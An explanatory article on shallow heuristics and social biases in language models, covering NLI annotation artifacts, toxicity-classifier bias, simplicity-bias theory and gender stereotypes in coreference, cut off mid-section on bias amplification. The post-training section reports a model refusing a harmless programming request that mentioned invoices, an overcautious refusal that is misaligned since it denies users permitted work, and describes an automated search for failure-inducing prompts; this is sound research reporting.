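# Social biases and shallow heuristics in language models: why they arise and how domain shift and adversarial inputs expose them

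## What are shallow heuristics and social biases, and when are they failures?

Shallow heuristics and social biases are two kinds of fault in computer programs that process language. Such programs learn from text that people wrote, and training tunes them to use any regularities in that text that help predict the right answer. Some regularities reflect what the text means. Others are surface features that tend to accompany the answer, such as the word "never", a sentence pattern or a person's name. A program that relies on a surface feature can do well in tests and then fail on text from another source, where the feature no longer accompanies the answer. The training text also contains people's associations about women and men, ethnic groups and religions, and programs often reproduce them. The two faults can coincide, as when a program treats the name of a social group as a sign of abuse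 because abusive comments in its training data mention the group so often.

### Two kinds of system and one standard task

A *classifier* sorts texts into fixed categories, such as toxic and harmless. Its developers usually start with a network that has learned, through *pretraining*, to predict missing or following words in a large amount of unlabeled text. They then *fine-tune* it by continuing its training on examples that people have labeled for one task. A *large language model*, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, also begins with pretraining, but on far more text. Its developers add *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and avoid harmful output. Post-training uses fine-tuning methods to shape the model's general behavior rather than to train it for one labeled task. Users then *prompt* the finished model by describing a task in words, perhaps with a few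 worked examples, which doesn't change the model's parameters.

Faults are easier to trace in a fine-tuned classifier than in a prompted model, because a researcher can count how often a word appears with a given label in the classifier's labeled dataset. A prompted model has no such dataset for the task, and a misleading association may come from the pretraining text, from post-training or from the examples in the prompt.

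Much of the older evidence on shallow heuristics comes from *natural language inference* (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (Joshi, Pan and He, 2022) uses the premise "The doctor was paid by the actor." This premise entails "The actor paid the doctor" and contradicts "The actor never paid the doctor." It leaves open whether "The teacher paid the doctor" is true, so that pair is labeled neutral.

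### Cues and shortcuts

The word "never" in that last sentence is a *cue*, a surface feature of a text that a model can use to predict the answer. In MultiNLI, a large NLI dataset, crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses, and a quick way to write a contradiction is to negate the premise. Negation words are therefore correlated with the label "contradiction". *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) used a version of the dataset in which only 1,521 of 206,175 training examples combined a negation word with entailment. A model can exploit this by answering "contradiction" whenever it finds a negation word, without comparing the two sentences. Such a rule is a *shallow heuristic*, or shortcut, because it relies on a cue and works on the training data but is not the task the model was meant to learn. It relies on a *spurious correlation*, one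 that holds in this dataset but may not hold in another. This correlation is also an *annotation artifact*, because it comes from the way people wrote the dataset.

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut by where it breaks. Some rules fit the training data and fail on fresh examples from the same source. That is ordinary overfitting, and developers catch it because they routinely hold back a random part of their dataset for testing. A shortcut passes this test and fails only on data that differ systematically from the training data, where the intended rule would still work. In their toy demonstration a network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures always sat at the top right or bottom left, the moons in the other two corners, and the network had picked up the corners.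 Once position no longer gave the answer away, it did no better than guessing. A held-out set with the same layout could never have shown this, since position and shape give the same answers there. (Training tends to favor the simpler of two rules that both work.)

Researchers use several names for the problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) treats shortcut learning, simplicity bias and the Clever Hans effect as one subject. Its experiments are on images. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his handler's involuntary signals.

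### Social bias

A *social bias* is an unjustified, systematic difference in how a model describes or treats people depending on their social group. The term covers stereotyped descriptions, unequal error rates and unequal decisions, and a measurement of one is weak evidence about the others.

When a language model describes people through stereotypes, it portrays some groups less favorably than others, which *Sociodemographic Bias in Language Models* (Gupta, Venkit and colleagues, 2023) calls representational harm. A familiar example is a model that associates doctors with male pronouns and nurses with female ones.

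Unequal error rates are easier to define. In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) measure error as ε = |Y − Ŷ|, the distance between the true answer Y and the prediction Ŷ. They call it an error disparity when the distribution of ε varies with an attribute of the people involved, such as age or gender. Their standard example is software that labels parts of speech. Developers traditionally trained it on Wall Street Journal articles, most of them written by middle-aged white men, and it is most accurate on that group's language.

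Decisions are the hardest to judge because judging them requires a standard. Shah and colleagues define an outcome disparity as a gap between the predicted outcomes for a group, Q(Ŷ|A), and an ideal distribution, P(Y|A), but one can't always look up the ideal. For instance, the present share of women in computer science may be the wrong target for a model that chooses pronouns for computer scientists. Amazon's hiring tool, which preferred men, is a clearer case. Geirhos and colleagues recount that removing applicants' names did not help because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges.

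A model may describe two groups in equally kind words and still reject qualified applicants from one of them more often. To test whether group membership itself affects the output, researchers often use a *counterfactual pair*, two texts that differ in only one feature, such as a name. Any change in the output must then come from that feature.

### A toxicity classifier on two forums

Websites use toxicity classifiers to find comments that are rude or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. Suppose a developer tests one on 1,000 comments from the forum that supplied its training data. Of these, 100 mention a certain social group, and 80 of those are toxic. The classifier has learned to flag every comment that mentions the group. On the other 900 comments, it is right 95% of the time. It gets 80 + 855 = 935 comments right and scores 93.5%, which most developers would accept.

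Then the owner moves it to another forum. People there also mention the group in 100 out of 1,000 comments, but only 10 of those 100 are toxic. The classifier works the same way as before.

| Comments | First forum: correct | Second forum: correct |
|---|---|---|
| Mention the group, toxic | 80 of 80 | 10 of 10 |
| Mention the group, harmless | 0 of 20 | 0 of 90 |
| No mention | 855 of 900 | 855 of 900 |
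| All | 935 of 1,000 (93.5%) | 865 of 1,000 (86.5%) |

Accuracy drops by seven points, and the classifier wrongly flags 90 harmless comments because they name a group. The rule is a shallow heuristic because mentioning a group is not the same as abusing it. It is also a social bias because the wrongly flagged comments come from people who talk about that group, often its own members.

The move is a *domain shift*, a change between the texts a model was trained or tuned on and those it processes in use. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) write this as P_train(X, Y) ≠ P_test(X, Y), where X is the text and Y is the label. Individual comments on the two forums might even look alike, but how often a mention goes with toxicity has changed.

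The developer could have found the fault before the move. Sagawa and colleagues form groups from the cue and the label together and look at the group where the model does worst. *Worst-group accuracy* is the accuracy in that group:

min over (a, y) of P(Ŷ = y | A = a, Y = y)

Here *a* is the value of the cue (mention or no mention) and *y* is the true label. On the first forum the classifier gets all 20 harmless mentions wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is 0% even though its average is 93.5%. Splitting by label is essential because accuracy over all 100 mentions is 80%, which looks like a mild weakness and hides the complete failure on harmless mentions. The benchmark *WILDS* (2020) applies the same split to real comments and takes the lowest accuracy over 16 groups, each combining an identity with a label.

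Real gaps are smaller than in this invented case, but they can be large. Sagawa and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, an early pretrained network, on MultiNLI and grouped the examples by their label and whether they contained negation. The network's test accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in the worst group, even though it classified at least 99.9% of the training examples in every group correctly. Du and colleagues review later work that found larger networks of the same design lost less accuracy on data from new sources.

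The measure requires someone to suspect the cue beforehand and label the examples for it. The group that matters may also be tiny. Twenty comments are not many to judge by, and in Delzer and Bender's image experiments, such examples were so scarce that choosing between models was unreliable.

An *adversarial input* is a text that someone writes or alters on purpose to make a model fail, whereas a domain shift is not deliberately aimed at the model. On either forum, a person who wants to abuse the group can replace its name with a code word, and a rule that looks for the name won't find it.

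### The real case

The two-forum example simplifies a real case. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, trained classifiers on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the training comments were toxic, as in the test set, then more than half of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

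Dixon and colleagues worked at Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, a toxicity classifier widely used by websites and researchers. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019) compared Perspective's first version with a later one built to reduce bias, and found that the bias was smaller but still present. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (2022) reported that a new model for the service had an average accuracy of 94.2% on a public set of comments and 82.6% on the identity group on which it scored worst.

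In a later outside audit, *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including Perspective. Perspective wrongly flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts in Civil Comments, a collection of fairly long reader comments, and 42.3% of those in HateXplain, a collection of short posts. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences with neutral words for marginalized groups were labeled "hate speech", so a rule that flags every sentence with such a word would be right about most of them but wrong about every harmless one.

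Identity words explain only part of the jump from 3.3% to 42.3%, because the two collections also differ in length, style and labeling. But when Hartmann and colleagues estimated how much each word added to Perspective's false alarms on HateXplain, "gay" was among the top five. They also tested the services on counterfactual pairs, replacing a word for a majority group with one for a minority. Most minority words raised the hate score, though only slightly for some groups, and words for LGBTQIA+ people raised it in every service. All five services also missed much hate speech that used coded language. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day, so Perspective will not be repaired again.

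### When a cue is fair evidence

Models should not ignore cues altogether, since nearly every word in a language correlates with some label in some task. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) lists several meanings that researchers have given to "spurious correlation", including a correlation with no apparent reason behind it and one that does not hold in general. The strictest definition covers every correlation between a single word and a label, so almost every word would count as a spurious cue. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, concludes that identifying which correlations are real threats requires knowledge of the subject.

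Joshi and colleagues draw a finer distinction using two probabilities. A feature's probability of necessity is how likely replacing it is to change the right label, and its probability of sufficiency is how likely adding it to a text that lacks it is to produce that label. A director's name in a film review scores low on both. A glowing review is still glowing if another name replaces Spielberg's, so a model should ignore the name. In NLI, however, deleting "never" from "The actor never paid the doctor" removes the contradiction, so even a perfect reader depends on the word. But negation doesn't determine the label alone, and a model is at fault when it uses negation instead of the rest of the sentence.

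In toxicity detection, group names seem to be relevant in some sentences and irrelevant in others. The identity word in "I am a gay man" should not affect the label, but whether "I hate all ___" is toxic depends on whether the blank holds a group of people or a vegetable. A classifier that ignored group names would therefore miss real abuse.

So a cue is a fault if its link to the answer doesn't hold where the model will be used, or if using the link there is unacceptable. The link doesn't hold for the director's name, or for the group mention on the second forum. On the first forum the link holds, at 80%, but the rule still silences 20 people who did nothing wrong. Bell and Wang (2024) write in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* that, in online abuse generally, the correlation between mentions of minorities and toxicity is true and stable, but a model that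 uses it still penalizes innocent mentions.

We cannot tell from the data alone whether a correlation is acceptable. Bell and Wang examined 287 papers on spurious correlations and found that only 12 defined them in causal terms, as a statistician would. Far more treated a correlation as a problem because it fails to generalize (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), or causes harm (28%). These criteria can conflict. Most nurses are women, so an image generator that draws every nurse as a woman relies on a correlation that generalizes well, but many people would still reject it.

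The harm a biased classifier does depends as much on how it is used as on the classifier itself. Dixon and colleagues imagine one that scores any comment with the word "gay" too high. If a website deletes high-scoring comments, it silences people who write about gay life. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, the same comments may appear sooner than others. And if the site publishes all reviewed comments in one batch, the error may not harm any writer.

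## Why do models learn shallow heuristics instead of the task?

A model learns a shallow heuristic when its training data contain a cue to the right answer, its training objective rewards using that cue, and its learning algorithm leads it to learn the cue before the task. Researchers disagree about how much each of these factors contributes. If the data were the only cause, cleaning the datasets would be enough to prevent shallow heuristics.

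### How cues get into the data

For each premise in MultiNLI and in SNLI, an older NLI dataset, a crowdworker wrote one hypothesis that was definitely true given the premise, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, looked for words that were unusually common under one label. Besides negation words, signs of contradiction in SNLI included "sleeping" and "cat". SNLI's premises are photo captions, and "sleeping" contradicts any activity they describe, while "cat" was probably common because so many of the photos showed dogs. For entailments, workers replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal", or deleted words from the premise. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose or cause that the caption left open. Because of these habits, a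 simple classifier could label about 67% of SNLI correctly from the hypotheses alone.

Gururangan and colleagues suggest that workers adopted these habits to write quickly, though they did not test this. The instructions probably contributed too, since even a worker with plenty of time could have copied the example in them. SNLI's guidelines gave "There are animals outdoors" as an entailment of "Two dogs are running through a field", and "animal" and "outdoors" became two of the strongest cues for entailment.

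### Should any single word predict the label?

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that every correlation between a single feature and the label is spurious in language understanding tasks. They call a task a *competency problem* if no single feature carries information about the label, so that p(y | xᵢ) is the same for every label y. They consider all language understanding tasks competency problems, because context can reverse the effect of any word. The word "amazing" may predict praise in film reviews because of how reviewers write, but a reader who knows English would not judge a review by that word alone.

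They also model how annotators break this condition. Take a task with two labels and a perfectly balanced pool of examples. An annotator draws an example, and if it combines a certain word with the less expected label, the annotator discards it with probability r and draws again. For every example with the word and the expected label, only 1 − r examples with the word and the other label survive. The expected label's share is therefore

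p(y | xᵢ) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With r = 0 the share is one half, and with r = 0.5 it is two thirds. The size of the dataset does not appear in the formula, so collecting more examples from the same annotators will not dilute the bias. (Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people really work this way, only that the resulting data look similar.)

To detect such a bias, they compare the label's observed share among the examples with the word, p̂, with the share p₀ expected if the word were uninformative:

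z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀)/n)

Here n is the number of times the word occurs. Suppose a word occurs in 400 hypotheses and 180 of them are contradictions. Then p̂ = 0.45, and p₀ = 1/3 because there are three labels. The denominator is √((1/3)(2/3)/400), or about 0.0236, which gives z ≈ 4.95.

That would be overwhelming evidence for one word picked in advance, since a one-sided test at the 1% level requires a z of only about 2.33. But SNLI has about 28,000 different words, so about 280 would pass at that level by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore divide the 1% by 28,000, which raises the cut-off to about 4.96. Our word just misses it and would pass with one more contradiction. If the word occurred 1,600 times at the same 45% rate, z would double to 9.9.

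Because z grows with n, the test flags common words that are mildly correlated with a label as well as rare words that are strongly correlated with one. In SNLI, "for" and "to" are correlated with neutral, and "there" and "near" with entailment. The test flagged far fewer words in a random sample of about a quarter of the dataset. The mild correlations also seem to affect models. Gardner and colleagues gave a network fine-tuned on SNLI single words with no other text. On average, the network gave entailment a probability 14.7 percentage points higher for the 50 words with the highest z for entailment than for the 50 with the lowest. One-word inputs are unnatural, though, and the network may treat the same words differently in full sentences.

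Eisenstein objects that words can predict labels without annotator bias. His toy reviews consist of a food, a verb that may be negated, and an adjective, as in "The pizza was delicious." If reviewers like pizza and dislike sushi, "pizza" predicts praise, even though swapping the foods would not change the sentiment of any review. A model should ignore that correlation. But "delicious" also predicts praise. Reviewers would have to call a good pizza "not disappointing" as often as "delicious" to make the verb and the adjective each uninformative on its own, and people don't write that way. Even in such a balanced dataset, the sentiment would depend on both words.

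A high z therefore shows that a word is informative, but not that using it is a mistake. Gardner and colleagues grant that relying on "amazing" is useful if the goal is to classify film reviews accurately, but they object to it when the goal is to test or build real understanding. The statistic works best as a screening tool, with someone who knows the task judging the words it flags.

### Cues in post-training data

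Developers of large language models assemble post-training data from many smaller datasets, each meant to teach a behavior such as writing code or refusing harmful requests. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) argues that models learn the incidental features of each dataset along with the behavior. For example, if the prompts in a coding dataset are unusually formal, a model may learn to treat formal language as a cue to write code.

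They built an automated search for such failures and ran it on models from late 2025. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Claude Haiku 4.5 said this was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct sum. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request that contained financial words such as "invoice" and "voucher". Because the search looks for prompts that cause failures, it doesn't measure how common they are in ordinary use. Rephrasing the prompts reduced the failure rate only slightly, so the failures were not just due to the exact wording.

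The companies behind these models do not publish their post-training data, so the cause of the models' failures can only be inferred. Murray and colleagues could check the cause in Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released all of its data, and they traced many of its failures to identifiable patterns in the examples. They also point out that NLI usually has a well-defined right answer, whereas post-training examples show that a model should sometimes refuse or contradict a user but rarely show exactly when it should stop.

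### Why average loss favors the cue

A cue in the data does no harm unless training makes use of it. Standard training adjusts a model f to minimize its average loss over N examples:

(1/N) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

The loss ℓ is large when the model gives the right answer a low probability, and every example has the same weight. In the version of MultiNLI described earlier, a model could misclassify every entailment example that contains a negation word and still be right on 99.3% of the training set.

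The exceptions to the cue gain influence as training proceeds. With the usual logistic loss, each example pushes on the model's output with a force of 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right answer. Take 1,000 examples with two labels, 990 of which follow the cue. At the start p is 0.5 for every example, so the 990 exert a total force of 495 and the ten exceptions a force of 5. Once the model follows the cue with 99% confidence, each of the 990 exerts a force of 0.01 and each exception a force of 0.99, so both groups exert the same total force of 9.9.

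*When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes that this shift can be strong enough that capable models still learn the intended rule. Under average loss, then, the model learns the cue first, but the exceptions eventually influence training. The model can then reduce its loss further by learning the task or by memorizing ten examples.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves, for one form of regression, a trade-off between test loss and reliance on a spurious feature. Using the feature can make predictions more accurate on new data from the same source, so a developer who picks the model with the best test score may be picking one that relies on it.

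### Why the simpler rule wins

*Simplicity bias* is the preference of neural networks for the simpler rule when a cue and the intended rule both fit the data. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes as well as possible using that feature alone. The boundary needs one piece if all positive examples have high values of the feature and all negative ones have low values, and four if the classes alternate in five bands.

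In one set of constructed datasets, a single-cut feature and many banded features each predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks relied only on the single-cut feature. Shuffling its values across examples reduced their accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the banded features, even 249 of them, had no effect. The networks could learn the banded features, and reached 100% accuracy with them once the single-cut feature was gone. In another dataset, the single-cut feature was right only 95% of the time and the banded features were always right. The networks still used only the single-cut feature and scored about 95% on the test set, so simplicity bias lowered their accuracy even without a domain shift.

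Shah and colleagues also prove a version of the result for a network with one hidden layer, trained by gradient descent on small random batches of examples. The data contain one single-cut feature and one three-band feature, both perfect predictors, plus many inputs of pure noise. With d inputs, the network's weight on the simple feature ends up roughly √d times its weight on the banded one. Their other evidence comes from constructed data and images, not text. They hypothesize that real spurious cues are the simple features. This seems plausible for NLI, where a model can detect "never" from one word but needs two whole sentences to judge entailment.

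LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, study a task closer to the structure of language. Two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the label depends on whether they differ. Neither input predicts the label alone, so with respect to those inputs this is a small competency problem, like a review whose sentiment depends on both "not" and "good". A third input, the cue, matches the label in all but a small share of examples. LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that a two-layer network learns the cue first and exponentially fast. The examples that follow the cue then produce little further learning, and the intended rule stays suppressed. As the number of inputs grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the examples that follow the cue and 0% on the exceptions, even with about as much data as the network would need to learn the rule without the cue.

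The proof assumes that the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. If the share stays constant, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence, which suggests that the network eventually learns the rule but does not forget the cue. This is consistent with the calculation for the ten exceptions, which had more influence once the model had learned the cue.

The training procedure may also matter. Li, Gai and Zhang (2026), in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, conclude that computing each update from the whole dataset favors shortcuts, while using small random batches favors the intended feature. LaBonte and Muthukumar also use random batches, but in their setting the network comes to rely on the cue. Li and colleagues assume that the network already has separate parts for the cue and the intended feature, whereas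 in LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof the network never learns the intended feature well enough to form such a part. Neither result establishes what happens in a language model.

How much data a model needs to get past a cue depends on how complex the alternatives are. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. A candidate model p has a total cost of

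L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the number of bits it takes to describe the model, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label caused by the model's imperfect predictions. Suppose a cue-based model takes 1,000 bits to describe and wastes 0.10 bits per label, while a model of the real task takes 21,000 bits and wastes 0.02. The cue is cheaper until the savings of 0.08 bits per label pay for the extra 20,000 bits, which happens at 250,000 examples.

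More data then helps, but only up to a point. With still more examples, a model can benefit from learning complicated cues that are specific to the sources of its training data. Marty and colleagues tested the theory on pictures of handwritten digits, with a color as the simple cue and an assortment of small watermarks as the complicated one, and report that networks switched between features as predicted. A text model might similarly learn to recognize which website a comment came from and adjust its answer. If so, a model trained on a large dataset from a few sources could stop relying on crude cues but still rely on subtle ones.

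### Why a large network can keep the cue

A network with enough parameters can fit every training example by using the cue for most of them and memorizing the exceptions. This is consistent with the BERT network described earlier, which fit nearly all of its training examples but did badly on its worst test group.

Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, explain why a model relies on a shallow cue by comparing how many training examples it would have to memorize with the cue and with the intended feature. Suppose 300 of 3,000 training examples go against the cue, and the intended feature is noisy enough to mislead the model on 600. The model then has to memorize 300 examples if it uses the cue and 600 if it uses the intended feature. In the linear models the paper analyzes, each memorized example adds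 to the size of the weights, and training converges to the smallest weights that fit all the data, so the model learns to use the cue.

Their theorem covers an extreme case, in which at least 2,000 of every 2,001 examples follow the cue and the cue is much less noisy than the intended feature. A sufficiently large linear model then misclassifies at least two thirds of the examples in its worst group. A model too small to memorize the training data misclassifies less than a quarter of its worst group if training gives the rare groups extra weight.

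Experiments on photographs showed the same pattern. The networks had to recognize blond hair, which was much more common among women in the training photos. Sagawa and colleagues weighted the examples so that each combination of hair color and gender counted equally. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of the photos in its worst group. Networks large enough to fit all the training photos misclassified more than 60% of their worst group, even though their average error was lower.

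Larger models do not always rely more on cues. Larger size did harm only with the extra weighting. Under plain average loss, the worst group did badly at every size. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (2021) found that under average loss, larger networks generally did no worse on that group, and that on MultiNLI, larger pretrained networks did better. Pretraining may make the intended features easier to use, and so make the task easier to learn.

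### Is the bias all in the data?

If the data were the whole cause, a model trained on balanced data should be free of the bias. Serrano, Dodge and Smith (2023), in *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models*, tried this with SNLI and two other datasets: QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences, and QQP, which asks whether two questions are duplicates. They gave each training example a weight, chosen so that thousands of words would each be spread as evenly as possible over the labels. (They also tried MultiNLI, but the weights made its imbalance worse.)

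They then fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained network similar to BERT, on the weighted data. For the words most strongly associated with a label, they compared the model's accuracy on test examples that had the word's usual label with its accuracy on examples that had a different one. A model that had not learned the association should have the same error rate on both.

| Dataset | Imbalance of single words, before and after | Imbalance of word pairs, before and after | Evidence of bias in RoBERTa after weighting |
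|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057, 0.040 | 0.059, 0.122 | Very strong |
| QNLI | 0.042, 0.012 | 0.134, 0.173 | None |
| QQP | 0.154, 0.047 | 0.215, 0.224 | Very strong |

The imbalance is how far, on average, a feature's label shares are from balanced. After weighting, the evidence of bias on SNLI and QQP was weaker, but the probability that chance would produce such a gap in accuracy was still at most about one in 80,000. Smaller networks trained from scratch showed strong evidence of bias on all three datasets, including QNLI. Pretraining therefore cannot be the only source of the bias, and on QNLI it may have protected against it.

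Serrano and colleagues conclude that bias cannot be treated purely as a data problem, but their experiment supports a narrower claim because the weighted data were still imbalanced. Single-word imbalance in SNLI fell by only 30%, while word-pair imbalance doubled, so the networks could have learned the old associations from the pairs. Weighting also gives a few unusual examples more influence without adding new ones. Some of those examples may be harder or badly labeled, which would lower accuracy on them even in an unbiased model.

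Shah and colleagues' experiments on constructed datasets are better evidence that reliance on shallow heuristics comes partly from the learner itself, because the networks ignored complex features that were perfect predictors. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) adds that simplicity bias can put some groups at a disadvantage even when the data is balanced and has no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

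### Why a model cannot simply ignore cues

Another approach, making the model ignore the cue, often fails because the model may need that cue for the task. Joshi and colleagues show this by comparing an irrelevant cue with a necessary one. The irrelevant cue was a pair of exclamation marks that they added to MultiNLI hypotheses, mostly neutral ones. The necessary cue was word overlap between premise and hypothesis. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in "The actor paid the doctor" lowers the overlap with the premise and also breaks the entailment, so a model has to consider shared words. But overlap is not sufficient, because two sentences can share all their words and still differ in meaning.

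Joshi and colleagues used a method that repeatedly removes from a network's internal representation any information a linear classifier could use to detect a cue. Removing information about exclamation marks had little effect on accuracy, but removing information about overlap sharply reduced accuracy on the examples where overlap was misleading. The removal should have helped on those examples, but the network needed the information to recognize how their sentences differed.

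Balancing the data had limits too. Joshi and colleagues trained a network only on high-overlap examples, with the labels evenly split so that overlap didn't predict the label, and tested it on low-overlap examples. It did poorly, especially on entailments. The two kinds of example require different knowledge. A high-overlap entailment may depend on knowing that "the whole week" means "the entire week", and a low-overlap one on knowing that northern Canada is cold. When they repeated the experiment with exclamation marks instead of overlap, performance barely differed between the groups.

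When a cue is necessary, a model still has to learn how it combines with the rest of the sentence, and some combinations, such as double negation, are rare even in large datasets. Joshi and colleagues suggest that these cases need more examples or larger models.

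## Why do models reproduce social biases, and is the cause the same?

A model can learn a social bias the same way it learns any other cue. If most doctors in its training text are men, "doctor" helps predict "he", and training rewards the model for using that link. Other biases come from the judgments of the people who labeled the data, and a model reproduces those even when it has learned its task perfectly.

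### Stereotypes in word vectors

Before pretrained networks such as BERT, language software often represented each word as a *word vector*, a list of about 300 numbers. An algorithm computes the vectors from a large collection of text and gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

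The differences between vectors are informative too. "Man" minus "woman" roughly equals "king" minus "queen", so a program can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to ..." by arithmetic. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) applied this arithmetic to vectors trained on Google News articles and got "homemaker" as the completion of "man is to computer programmer as woman is to ...".

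The algorithm learns such associations from the contexts in which words appear, not just from how often the words occur together. Bolukbasi and colleagues point out that "male nurse" is several times more common than "female nurse", presumably because writers mention a nurse's gender when it is unexpected. The vector for "nurse" is nevertheless closer to "female" than to "male". Gender can also link words whose meanings don't involve it. "Receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", and Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute 67% of the association between "receptionist" and "softball" to gender.

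Caliskan-Islam, Bryson and Narayanan (2016), in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora necessarily contain human biases*, measured associations of this kind with a test borrowed from psychology. The Implicit Association Test records how quickly people sort words into paired categories, and people are faster when flowers share a category with pleasant words than when insects do. The version for word vectors replaces speed with similarity. For a word w, a set A of pleasant words and a set B of unpleasant ones, the association is

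s(w, A, B) = mean of cos(w, a) over A − mean of cos(w, b) over B

To compare two sets of words, such as flowers and insects, the test takes the difference between their average associations and divides it by the standard deviation of the associations of all the words in both sets. The result can be at most 2. With vectors trained on 840 billion words of web text, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects by 1.50, and European American names more than African American names by 1.41. These numbers measure how cleanly the two sets separate, and can't be used to compare the text's prejudice with a person's because the human test measures something else.

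Software built on the vectors can reproduce the difference. Suppose a simple program rates film reviews by adding up how pleasant each word is. Replacing an actor's European American name with an African American one then lowers the review's score.

In the same vectors, the strength of a job's association with female words also closely tracked the percentage of its American workers who were women, with a correlation of 0.90 across 50 occupations. Models learn both the racial prejudice and the employment statistics as regularities in how people use words.

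### Occupation as a cue to who "she" is

A pronoun resolver is a program that identifies who a pronoun refers to. If a paramedic "performed CPR on the passenger even though she knew it was too late", "she" refers to the paramedic. If the sentence instead ends with "she was already dead", "she" refers to the passenger. The pronoun's gender is irrelevant in both cases, but a resolver that has learned to associate paramedics with men may still use it.

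*Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Rudinger, Naradowsky and colleagues, 2018) introduced Winogender, a test made of 720 such sentences covering 60 occupations. Human readers chose the intended answer 94.9% of the time. Among pairs of sentences that differed only in whether the pronoun was male or female, a resolver based on handwritten rules gave different answers for 68%, a statistical one for 28% and a neural one for 13%.

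Another paper titled *Gender Bias in Coreference Resolution* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a similar test, WinoBias, in which each sentence mentions two occupations. In half of the sentences, the pronoun refers to someone in a job held mostly by people of that gender. In the other half, the stereotype suggests the wrong person. On the harder type of sentence, which requires knowledge of the situation to resolve, the best resolver of the time had an F1 score of 76.0 out of 100 when the stereotype suggested the right person and 49.4 when it suggested the wrong one. F1 accounts for both the links a resolver misses and those it wrongly makes. The average gap across three resolvers and both types of sentence was 21.1 points.

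The fault barely showed in ordinary documents. When Zhao and colleagues swapped the genders throughout a set of texts from OntoNotes, the source of the resolver's training data, the resolver's score fell only from 66.4 to 65.9. The resolver used other clues to who is meant, which ordinary documents usually offer and WinoBias removes.

Zhao and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in the resolver's training data, OntoNotes. Over 80% of the people it refers to with a gendered pronoun are male, and mentions of men are more than twice as likely as mentions of women to include a job title. The resolver also used word vectors, which could contribute stereotypes. The researchers replaced people's names with codes, then changed the vectors and the training data. Less biased vectors reduced the gap on the harder sentences from 26.6 points to 7.9. Adding a gender-swapped copy of every training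 document instead reduced it to 5.9, and making both changes reduced it to 1.1.

The average score on these sentences hardly changed, because the resolver lost about as much on the stereotyped sentences as it gained on the others. Its use of occupation had helped it when the stereotype matched the correct answer.

These tests can reveal a bias but cannot rule one out, as Rudinger and colleagues say about their own test. Some errors may also come from difficulty with the pronoun itself rather than from associating the job with a gender, since *WinoPron* (2024) found that resolvers had more trouble with object forms such as "him" and with less common pronouns.

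### How a model exaggerates a pattern

A model can also make a skewed pattern more extreme. According to Rudinger and colleagues, 38.5% of American managers were women, but only 5.18% of the mentions of managers in a large collection of web news were female. The three resolvers, judging by their behavior on Winogender, treated no managers as women. The drop to 5.18% was already in the news text, while the drop to zero happened because a resolver has to pick one answer, which can turn a difference in probability into an absolute rule.

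Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, measured this second effect, which they call bias amplification. Their models labeled images, naming the activity in a picture and who was doing it. For an activity o and a gender g, the bias score is the share of the pictures in which that gender appears:

b(o, g) = c(o, g) / Σ c(o, g′)
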